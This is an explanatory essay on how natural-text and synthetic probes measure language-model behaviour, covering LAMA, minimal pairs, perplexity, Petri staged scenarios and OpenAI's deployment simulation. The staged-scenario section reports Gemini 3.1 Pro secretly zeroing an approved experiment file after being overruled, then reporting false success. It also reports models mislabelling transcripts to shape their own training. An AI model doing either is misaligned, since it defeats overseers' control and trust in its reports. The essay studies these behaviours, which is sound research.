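# Natural-text and synthetic probes of language-model behaviour: what each can and cannot show

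## What are natural-text and synthetic probes?

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict words, and today's chatbots run on such models. Researchers study a model's behaviour mostly by giving it inputs and looking at its replies. A probe is an input, or a set of inputs, used in this way. A natural-text probe uses text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as a sentence from Wikipedia or a real user's request. A synthetic probe uses text that a researcher, a template or another model produced for the test.

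Invented material is common in benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% relied at least partly on constructed ones. Yet people usually want to know how a model will behave once the public has it, such as whether it will get its facts right or mislead someone.

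### The other meaning of "probe"

The same literature also uses "probe" in a different sense, for a trained classifier. When a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes how researchers train a separate program to predict some property from these numbers. In his notation, the model f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is the representation at layer l, and the classifier g maps f_l(x) to a property z. In his example, f judges the sentiment of a text, and g is trained to predict parts of speech from f's representations. If g succeeds, the representations contain information about parts of speech, but g's accuracy does not show whether f uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, still defines a probe as a classifier.

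A behavioural probe scores the model's own outputs, without training an extra classifier or examining the model's internals. In Belinkov's set-up, the score instead measures the performance of g, a classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

### One fact, asked two ways

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, wanted to find out how many facts the models of the time had learned in training. They built a behavioural probe called LAMA ("language model analysis") from several collections of facts. They turned each fact into a fill-in-the-blank sentence and counted a model as knowing the fact if it could supply the missing word. One of the collections, Google-RE, covers where and when people were born and where they died. Each of its facts comes with a short supporting passage from Wikipedia, so a tester can present the same fact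 in either a sentence written for the test or the Wikipedia passage. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested models both ways in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*.

For example, both kinds of probe can test a model on the birth year of the singer Tan Jiexi. The synthetic probe puts the singer's name into the template "[X] (born [blank])", where [blank] is the hidden word, to give "Tan Jiexi (born [blank])". The natural-text probe is the Wikipedia sentence with the year hidden: "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, [blank] in Shenzhen, China), is a Chinese singer-songwriter".

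The missing year is the same in both, but the context differs. The Wikipedia sentence has a day and month before the blank, so hardly anything except a year will fit, and it also includes a city and a profession. Natural text can also omit information. The passage for Dennis B. Sullivan, "Sullivan was born in Chippewa Falls Wisconsin in [blank]", adds a town but leaves out his first name. Because the two versions differ in several ways, if a model gets one right and the other wrong, that result alone can't identify the cause. Within the template, only the name changes between Tan and Sullivan.

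A template such as "Tan Jiexi (born [blank])" isn't a full sentence, and its odd form may cause a model to miss a year that it could produce in a more familiar setting. Petroni and colleagues found that some wordings got an answer where others failed, and concluded that a template score is a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. Shaier and colleagues found that template and natural-text versions of a probe often ranked models in a different order.

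### The range between the extremes

Few probes are purely natural or purely synthetic. *K-Bench* (2026) is at the natural end, since it uses unaltered requests that scientists made to AI agents. Hiding one word of a Wikipedia sentence changes the text slightly, and rewriting the sentence changes it more. Petroni and colleagues took the question "Who developed the theory of relativity?" from an existing question set and rewrote it by hand as a statement with a blank at the end. Some probes test the effect of the edit itself. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, swapped British for American words in real sentences ("aubergine" for "eggplant") to see whether an English-to-Dutch translation system would change anything else.

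Semi-natural probes insert naturally occurring text into a frame written by researchers. Dankers and colleagues wrote frames like "The man reads an article about ..." and completed them with phrases from translation corpora, such as "the development of ascites in rats with liver cirrhosis". They generated their fully synthetic sentences from ten templates, filling every slot with a word from a fixed list. These sentences are easy to control but simple, averaging nine tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with sixteen for sentences in the corpora.

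Researchers can also alter templates systematically. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two altered versions of LAMA. In one, the researchers inserted a negation into each template or question. In the other, they put a wrong word and a question mark, such as "Talk?", before the statement to test whether the model would give that word as its answer.

Prompts written by another model are harder to place as natural or synthetic. Some are as stiff as templates, while others are close to natural text. For example, *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) took examples from real user logs, had a model write new tasks like them, and then had human experts pick the best candidates and refine them. The least natural probes are strings of nonsense words or random tokens. These have no meaning, so a tester can use them to study only how the model handles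 form.

The labels in the literature do not follow this range closely. LAMA also includes common-sense statements from a public collection, with one word hidden. Petroni and colleagues call such a sentence a template, whereas Shaier and colleagues count both these items and the hand-rewritten questions as template-free. Checking what someone did to the text is safer than relying on the label.

### Wording, sampling and scoring

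"Natural" describes who wrote the text. Whether the items are also typical of real use, as people often assume, depends on how the tester selected them. How to score the output is a separate choice. Reviewers of the field record these properties separately. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) examined 90 tests of social bias and recorded the origin of each test's prompts (the researchers themselves, crowd workers, a corpus or a model) separately from its metric. Bean and colleagues recorded item source, sampling method and metric separately, and found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling.

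Real prompts mislead most often when someone has selected them for being hard. *WildBench* (2024) took 1,024 tasks from a million real chatbot conversations, keeping those challenging enough to tell models apart. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that had already made a model misbehave, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) similarly kept only the opening messages from real conversations where ChatGPT's reply had broken one of the paper's design requirements, which left 322.

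Suppose one real message in a thousand triggers a fault in a model. If a tester keeps only those messages, the model's fault rate on the resulting set is 100%, even though every message is natural text. The set is useful for checking whether a new model still fails where the old one did, but it doesn't directly estimate how often users will encounter the fault.

A probe can also use machine-written text with a mix of situations meant to be typical. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, for example, sampled uniformly from the logs so that its scenarios would follow the same distribution as real ones.

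Although the choices are separate, one can constrain another. *K-Bench* describes a rival benchmark, RealClawBench, which rebuilt 281 tasks from real programming sessions so that software could check the results. This scoring method limited the sample to tasks for which someone could write a checker. *K-Bench* kept its requests intact and had to rely on judges for all of the scoring.

### Two kinds of structure-only test

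A structure-only test is one whose result depends on form alone. This can come about at either end of the exchange.

In one kind of synthetic probe, the content of the input is arbitrary. Dankers and colleagues quote the command "walk twice after jump thrice" from SCAN, a dataset of artificial instructions that a model has to carry out. The right response is three jumps followed by two walks. Replacing "jump" with "run" doesn't change the problem, because the difficulty lies entirely in how "twice", "thrice" and "after" combine, though the scorer still checks the whole answer.

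In the other kind, the scorer checks only the form of the output. For example, a clinic might pass patients' emails to a model and ask for the appointment date in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A checker that confirms only that the reply is valid JSON with a "date" field will pass a reply with the wrong date. The emails are natural text, but the test is still structure-only. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% asked for structured responses such as JSON in at least some items, though they may have scored other things too. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skill with the format separately, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for a failure at the task.

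### What makes a test informative

Synthetic text is useful because the tester can change one feature and hold the rest constant. *TSNLP*, a 1990s project on test suites for language software, made such control a design principle. It kept test sentences short, restricted the vocabulary, and presented each grammatical phenomenon alone or in planned combinations.

The argument over control is older than language models. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik held that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. He was opposing a laboratory tradition that simplified situations to vary one cause at a time. In 1995, Oepen and Netter contrasted test suites, which are systematic collections of sentences, with test corpora of naturally occurring text. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) recounts that they wanted the two to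 complement each other. Test suites then received little attention for a couple of decades. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes their revival as "challenge sets", at a time when most benchmarks came from corpora and so reflected how often each construction occurs in ordinary text.

In exchange, natural text offers ecological validity, which is how closely a test's conditions resemble those in which people apply its conclusions. Benchmarks on climate change, for example, can lack it. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks concentrate on science and fact-lookup, whereas users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations.

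A probe can use real wording and still lack ecological validity. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide ecological validity into the content of the input, the task, and the context of the exchange. They kept the content fixed by sending identical prompts to seven systems through both the API, which programmers use, and the public chat window. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, though the companies don't disclose whether both routes use exactly the same model.

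Some writers use "ecological validity" to mean how well results generalise. That is closer to predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts some other measurement, such as the error rate after release. A test can predict behaviour in a setting it doesn't resemble. For example, an optician's chart looks nothing like a motorway, but it may still forecast fairly well who will misread the signs.

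Prevalence is the share of replies in real use that show a given behaviour. Estimating it requires a representative sample, often a very large one. Williams and colleagues measured a fault they call calculator hacking at 35.2 cases per 100,000 in real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 0.35 cases on average.

Rank correlation is the usual tool for comparing two tests. It is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely the tests agree in their ranking of the same models. Here are five invented models with their scores on a natural-text test and a template test. Column d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

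| Model | Natural text, % correct | Rank | Template, % correct | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 1 | 31 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 65 | 2 | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 58 | 3 | 28 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 41 | 4 | 12 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 5 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's formula, for n models without ties, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. (Where models tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, which is how Wang and colleagues handle it.)

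The ρ of 0.8 measures only how well the two rankings agree, so it would be the same if the average score had not dropped from about 53% to 27%. When there are few models, a change in one model's rank can also alter ρ a lot. If A fell to last place on the template test while the other four kept their natural-text order, the squared rank differences would add up to 20 and ρ would be 0. A high ρ can also occur by chance. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more with any fixed ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well about one time in fifteen.

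## What can a synthetic probe show that natural text cannot?

When two synthetic probes differ in only one feature, a tester can attribute a change in the model's output to that feature if the change is larger than chance would explain. The two versions of Tan Jiexi's birth year didn't allow that conclusion.

### Minimal pairs and nonsense sentences

A minimal pair is two strings that differ in one element. Linguists often build them around subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are" (grammatical) and "The keys to the cabinet is" (ungrammatical). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester can feed it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Testers usually compare the logarithms of these probabilities, which are negative and closer to zero for likelier words. If a model assigns "are" a log-probability of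 -1.2 and "is" one of -2.9, the difference is 1.7, so "are" is about e^1.7, or 5.5, times as probable.

A model that simply favoured "are" would also pass this item. The tester can check by changing the number of each noun separately. These figures are invented:

| Input | log P(are) | log P(is) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | -1.2 | -2.9 | 1.7 |
| The keys to the cabinets | -1.0 | -4.0 | 3.0 |
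| The key to the cabinet | -4.5 | -0.9 | -3.6 |
| The key to the cabinets | -2.6 | -1.1 | -1.5 |

Changing "keys" to "key" lowers the difference by 5.3 before "cabinet" and by 4.5 before "cabinets". Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" raises it by only 1.3 or 2.1, depending on the subject. So the subject determines the verb here, although the nearer noun has some effect. Linguists call an intervening noun an attractor when its number differs from the subject's. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) reports that attractors raised the error rates of both people and recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time.

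Even with all four versions, a model might rely on what it has learned about keys and cabinets rather than on grammar. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, give the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where a network could get the verb right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, they replaced every content word in real sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, leaving words like "the" and "for" unchanged. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

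Treated this way, the cabinet sentence might become "The moments to the carpet are / is". Suppose the model now scores "are" at -2.4 and "is" at -3.3. Its preference for "are" has shrunk from 1.7 to 0.9, but it still prefers the correct verb. Familiarity with keys can't explain the remaining preference and, because the sentence is nonsense, neither can meaning or common word combinations.

Gulordava and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Wikipedia in four languages and tested them on both kinds of sentence. For comparison, they also tested a model that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%.

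| Language | Network, original | Network, nonsense | Word counts, original | Word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The word-count model beat guessing on the original sentences in every language, so part of a good score there requires no grasp of sentence structure. It did about as well on nonsense sentences as always picking the more frequent form. The networks scored 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense than on the original sentences but stayed well above guessing, which is fair evidence that they had learned something about structure.

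The English result is the weakest because it rests on only 41 original sentences and two constructions. In one of them, accuracy was higher on the nonsense sentences (82.5%) than on the originals (67.5%). Gulordava and colleagues attribute the lower score to ambiguous originals such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where both forms are acceptable because "needs" can also be a noun.

Minimal pairs have remained useful with later models. An earlier study asked several chat-era models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, and concluded that they said yes too readily and couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) re-examined those materials using minimal pairs, and also gave GPT-4 and three older OpenAI models the exact prompt that people had seen. It concluded from the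 same data that the models captured human judgements well.

### Sentences built to make models disagree

Gulordava and colleagues chose in advance which feature to test, whereas Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for failures nobody had thought of. They compared nine models, all now historical, ranging from tables of two-word sequences to GPT-2. A hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and picked the one they would be more likely to encounter. A model scored a point when it gave the higher probability to the sentence the person had picked.

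With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the nine models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even the table of two-word sequences did quite well. The models nearly always preferred the same sentence, so these pairs could not distinguish them.

Golan and colleagues then searched the corpus for pairs of sentences on which two models disagreed. For example, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA did the reverse. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. The Roche sentence may be more likely on Reddit, where people discuss the video games he appears in, but the study judged models against human expectations. On pairs like these, six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling, which is the accuracy reached by predicting each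 person's choices from other people's.

A corpus contains only sentences that people have written, so the last step was to make new ones. The procedure starts from a real sentence and replaces its words one at a time. Each replacement must lower the sentence's probability under one model while keeping its probability under another at least as high as the original sentence's. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the procedure produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability and ELECTRA assigned a probability at least as high as the original's. With the models' roles reversed, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

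The search for synthetic sentence pairs needs no human judgements. If two models disagree about which sentence is more likely, at least one of them must be wrong, and people are needed only afterwards to judge which. On these pairs, the weakest models scored far below 50%, and only GPT-2 was not significantly below the noise ceiling.

GPT-2 also failed when Golan and colleagues paired each synthetic sentence with the natural sentence it came from. They used pairs in which a model rated the synthetic sentence at least as probable as the original. People systematically chose the original, so every model scored below chance.

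These failures were hard to see in natural text because a sentence with common word sequences is usually also grammatical and sensible, so a model that tracks only the sequences looks much like one that also tracks grammar and meaning. The optimised sentences separate these properties. Selection alone achieves some of this, though, since hand-picked natural pairs had already distinguished most of the models. And because Golan and colleagues looked for pairs on which models disagree, a score below 50% on those pairs doesn't mean that a model is usually wrong about English.

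*Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) later compared newer models with people, using ratings from 126 people on 500 pairs of sentences with their parts in different orders. The GPT-2 and OLMo families came closest to the human ratings. Instruction-tuned models were often further from them than their base versions. Nobody had optimised these pairs against the models, so the study leaves open whether current models have blind spots like GPT-2's.

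### How an average hides a lost fact

Perplexity is the most common score for how well a model predicts natural text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that a model assigns to each actual token, given all the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better. If a model's perplexity is 5, its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

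The average treats all tokens alike. Imagine a passage of 1,000 tokens in which ten tokens repeat a name from much earlier in the book, and compare three invented models:

| Model | Probability of each of 990 ordinary tokens | Probability of each of 10 name tokens | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, name tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.93 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 5.15 | 100 |
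| C | 0.21 | 0.01 | 4.91 | 100 |

Model B cannot predict the name, but its overall perplexity is less than 5% worse than A's. Model C cannot predict it either, yet its perplexity is lower than A's because a tiny gain on 990 easy tokens outweighs a complete failure on ten.

As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, which grows until memory runs out. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposes StreamingLLM, which keeps the stored results for the first four tokens and the most recent ones and discards the rest. The first four matter because models direct a large share of their attention to them, whatever they contain. On one long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020.

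Perplexity rises when a model collapses completely. With StreamingLLM, it stayed stable across more than four million tokens of books, but that result alone does not show that the models could use all of that text.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a synthetic recall test. They fed a model lines of information and asked about a line a set distance back. The percentage of correct answers depended on whether that line was still in the cache:

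| Distance to the answer | Cache of 2,048 tokens | Cache of 4,096 tokens | Cache of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 |
| 2,300 tokens | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 |
| 3,450 tokens | 0.00 | 68.20 | 58.30 |
| 4,600 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 |

At 2,300 tokens, the columns differ only in cache size, so cache size must explain the jump from 0% to 61.6%. Perplexity did not show this benefit. For Llama-2-7B, it was 9.08 with the 2,048-token cache and 9.59 with the 4,096-token cache, slightly worse with the larger cache. The recall test used a different variant of Llama-2, trained on longer texts, so the two sets of results do not come from the same model. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and advised against using the method for questions about long documents.

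Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested whether averaging perplexity over all tokens hides its relationship to accuracy. On a retrieval task, they computed perplexity separately for the answer tokens and the surrounding text. Perplexity on the answer tokens closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the rest hardly tracked it.

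Ordinary text doesn't come with marked answers, so LongPPL, a revised version of perplexity, uses a model's predictions to find the tokens that depend on distant text. The model predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the gain from the distant text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2, which means that the full text made them more than seven times as probable. LongPPL averages only over tokens with a high gain, leaving out those that the model predicts badly even with the full text. Across models, it had a correlation of -0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, while ordinary perplexity on the same reports had almost no correlation with those scores.

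The natural text therefore contained the evidence, but finding it required a controlled comparison of the same token in that text with and without its distant context.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust ordinary perplexity as a measure of long-text ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity doesn't track this ability across different models, but did track it among versions of LLaMA2-7B that had been extended to longer texts in different ways. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from 26 models of about seven billion parameters, which shared training data and an extension method but differed in details of their architecture. Their scores on HELMET, a long-text benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and their average prediction error (loss) while training on long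 texts explained only 6% of the variation. It seems safest to use perplexity for comparing closely related models, and to check even those comparisons with a recall test.

Perplexity itself may also be biased towards less confident models, especially on long inputs, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) describes the opposite distortion, where a few very badly predicted tokens dominate the average. Both are reasons to check how the errors are distributed before relying on a single number.

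### Staged scenarios for rare and grave conduct

Researchers stage situations to test for conduct that is too rare or too dangerous to wait for. If a model did something harmful once in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Logs also can't show what a model would do with powers that nobody has given a model yet.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of that name for testing models in invented scenes. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe the situation and the behaviour of interest. In one example, a wealth-management firm asks for portfolio advice, and a file shows that new instructions tomorrow will make the adviser favour high-risk investments for every client, to raise fees. One model, the auditor, turns the seed into a scene for the target, which is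 the model under test. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. If one approach fails, the auditor can roll back the conversation and try another. A judge model then reads the transcript, extracts the important passages and scores the target on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Researchers read the transcripts with the most striking scores.

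*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report published on Anthropic's research blog, used Petri. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a fictional project to remove another model's capacity for introspection. Messages in its workspace show that it has already objected and that the project lead has overruled it. In the report's transcript, Gemini replaced the approved file for the experiment with one full of zeros, so that the run would appear to succeed without removing anything. It reported success and admitted the change only when the lead asked directly.

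One such transcript is enough to show that the model can behave this way in at least one situation. Lynch and colleagues then ran the scenario 20 times on each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and ten other models in none.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Gemini secretly sabotages 55% of anything in real use. Write P(s) for how often a situation s arises and P(b | s) for how often the model shows behaviour b when it does. The prevalence of b is then

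P(b) = Σ P(s) × P(b | s),

summed over all situations. The 20 runs estimate P(b | s) for one situation and contain no information about P(s). If that situation arose once in 10,000 sessions, it would contribute 5.5 cases per 100,000 sessions. If it arose once in ten million, it would contribute 5.5 cases per 100 million.

The estimate for the single situation is also rough. Lynch and colleagues use Wilson's formula for their error bars, and for 11 cases in 20 runs it gives a 95% interval from about 34% to 74%. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues say 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models by how often it occurs.

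The researchers' search for failures makes it even harder to rank models. They developed this scenario mostly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so it may contain details that make those models especially likely to fail. They point out that a low failure rate in another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make it fail. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it would outside a test.

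Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this trouble, because the scenario is the same on both sides. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant". In one condition, the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used as negative examples to train future models out of such behaviour. In another, it said this about transcripts labelled "compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the first condition and 16.7% in the second. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4% and 3.3% of calls.

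These two prompts are a minimal pair. They have the same transcript and correct answer, so the difference in the model's responses must come from the stated use of the label. Real logs would rarely contain the same case with both uses stated.

### Shortcuts, frames and invented populations

A synthetic probe controls only the features that the tester thought to vary. Replacing real words with nonsense words, for instance, doesn't remove clues that depend on position. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) recounts the objection that networks may pass agreement tests by copying the number of the first noun to every later verb. This shortcut gives the right verb form in both "The keys to the cabinet are" and its nonsense version. It would fail on "The cabinet that the keys open", where the verb agrees with the second noun, so a tester who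 suspects this shortcut needs to add sentences of that kind.

Staged scenarios can also contain shortcuts. Using Petri, Anthropic found that models acting as company agents sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing. These models seem to be responding partly to the form of the story, in which an insider uncovers a secret. If the scenarios had involved only serious crimes, the reports would have looked like moral judgement.

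The choice of frame can also change the result. When Lynch and colleagues added a stricter definition of "compliant" to the labelling task, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its replies now contained no valid label, and most of those were refusals. With Opus 4.8, raising the output limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the measured rate of wrong labels from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the lower limit had cut off some replies before the label. Each of these numbers is a result for one prompt and one set of limits, not the model's true rate of mislabelling. If a tester reports only one frame, the reader can't tell how much the result depends on it.

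A synthetic result also holds only for the population of items the tester built. Golan and colleagues note that eight-word English sentences may be too short to test links between distant words. The labelling rates come from 90 calls per condition on the same 18 transcripts. More calls would narrow the error bars but add no new situations, and the error bars do not measure how the model would label a different kind of transcript.

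A score averaged over many scenarios depends on which scenarios are included. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and warned that the overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", since many seeds aren't designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Suppose ten of the 111 seeds are designed to elicit shutdown avoidance, and a model shows it in all ten and only those ten. Its average is 9%. Adding 100 seeds on other topics would lower the average to under 5%, though the model hasn't changed. Two models can still be compared on the same seeds, and Anthropic considers the relative scores generally informative.

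## What can natural text show, and where does it run out?

A staged scenario can show how often a model misbehaves in one situation, but not how often that situation comes up. A representative sample of real conversations contains situations about as often as users create them, so the share of replies that show a fault directly estimates how common that fault is. The sample may also contain faults that nobody tested for, because users do things that testers don't imagine.

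Developers want this information before they release a model, but at that point the public has not used it. To get around this, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations from an older model and replayed them with the new one, a method they call deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Imagine that someone asks GPT-5.2 for help with a household budget, gets a reply, and then asks what 15% of 2,340 is. Deployment simulation keeps the conversation up to and including that last question. This part is the prefix. It discards GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and a newer model, say GPT-5.4, answers instead. The whole procedure has six steps:

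1. Researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic in the product they want to simulate, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a set-up that imitates the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the graders. A grader here is a model with a fixed prompt that decides whether a reply shows a particular fault.
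5. The share of simulated replies with each fault becomes the forecast of its prevalence after release.
6. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and the other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to work in the background.

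Even this sample of ChatGPT conversations comes only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts apply to the remaining traffic.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, so they could not have tuned the forecasts to them. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered the final forecasts on 20 April, and first inspected the outcomes on 21 April. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

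### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had already made a model misbehave. Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three successive releases after GPT-5. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

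Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category. No model failed any of its extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and predicted no change. Those ties are a weakness in the test set, but they are not predictions in the wrong direction. Without them, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

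The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling from 1 to 2 counts the same as a doubling from 100 to 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

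For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the outcomes. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, so the simulation adds little by this measure. Both correlations are high because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next.

Williams and colleagues had registered a stricter test of the same comparison. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate is p and K of N real replies show the fault, the loss is

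L = −(1/N) [K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

and a lower loss is better. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the simulation's loss minus the loss from reusing GPT-5.2's rate, multiplied by 100,000, so a negative number favours the simulation.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
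| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which would have been impossible from GPT-5.2's rate alone. But it also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's, and it rose. Compared with a forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rates, the simulation had lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly higher loss on average.

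The researchers tested for an overall gain by calculating how often the average would favour the simulation at least this much if the sign of each category's difference were random. This would happen 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the study doesn't support an overall gain over assuming that nothing changes. It doesn't rule one out either, because two or three common faults dominate the average.

The blinded forecasts had looked better at first (p = 0.20). The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had favoured their method. They corrected this and a separate error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. After the second correction, the simulation still had the lower loss in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this result as confirmatory because they made that correction after seeing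 the outcomes.

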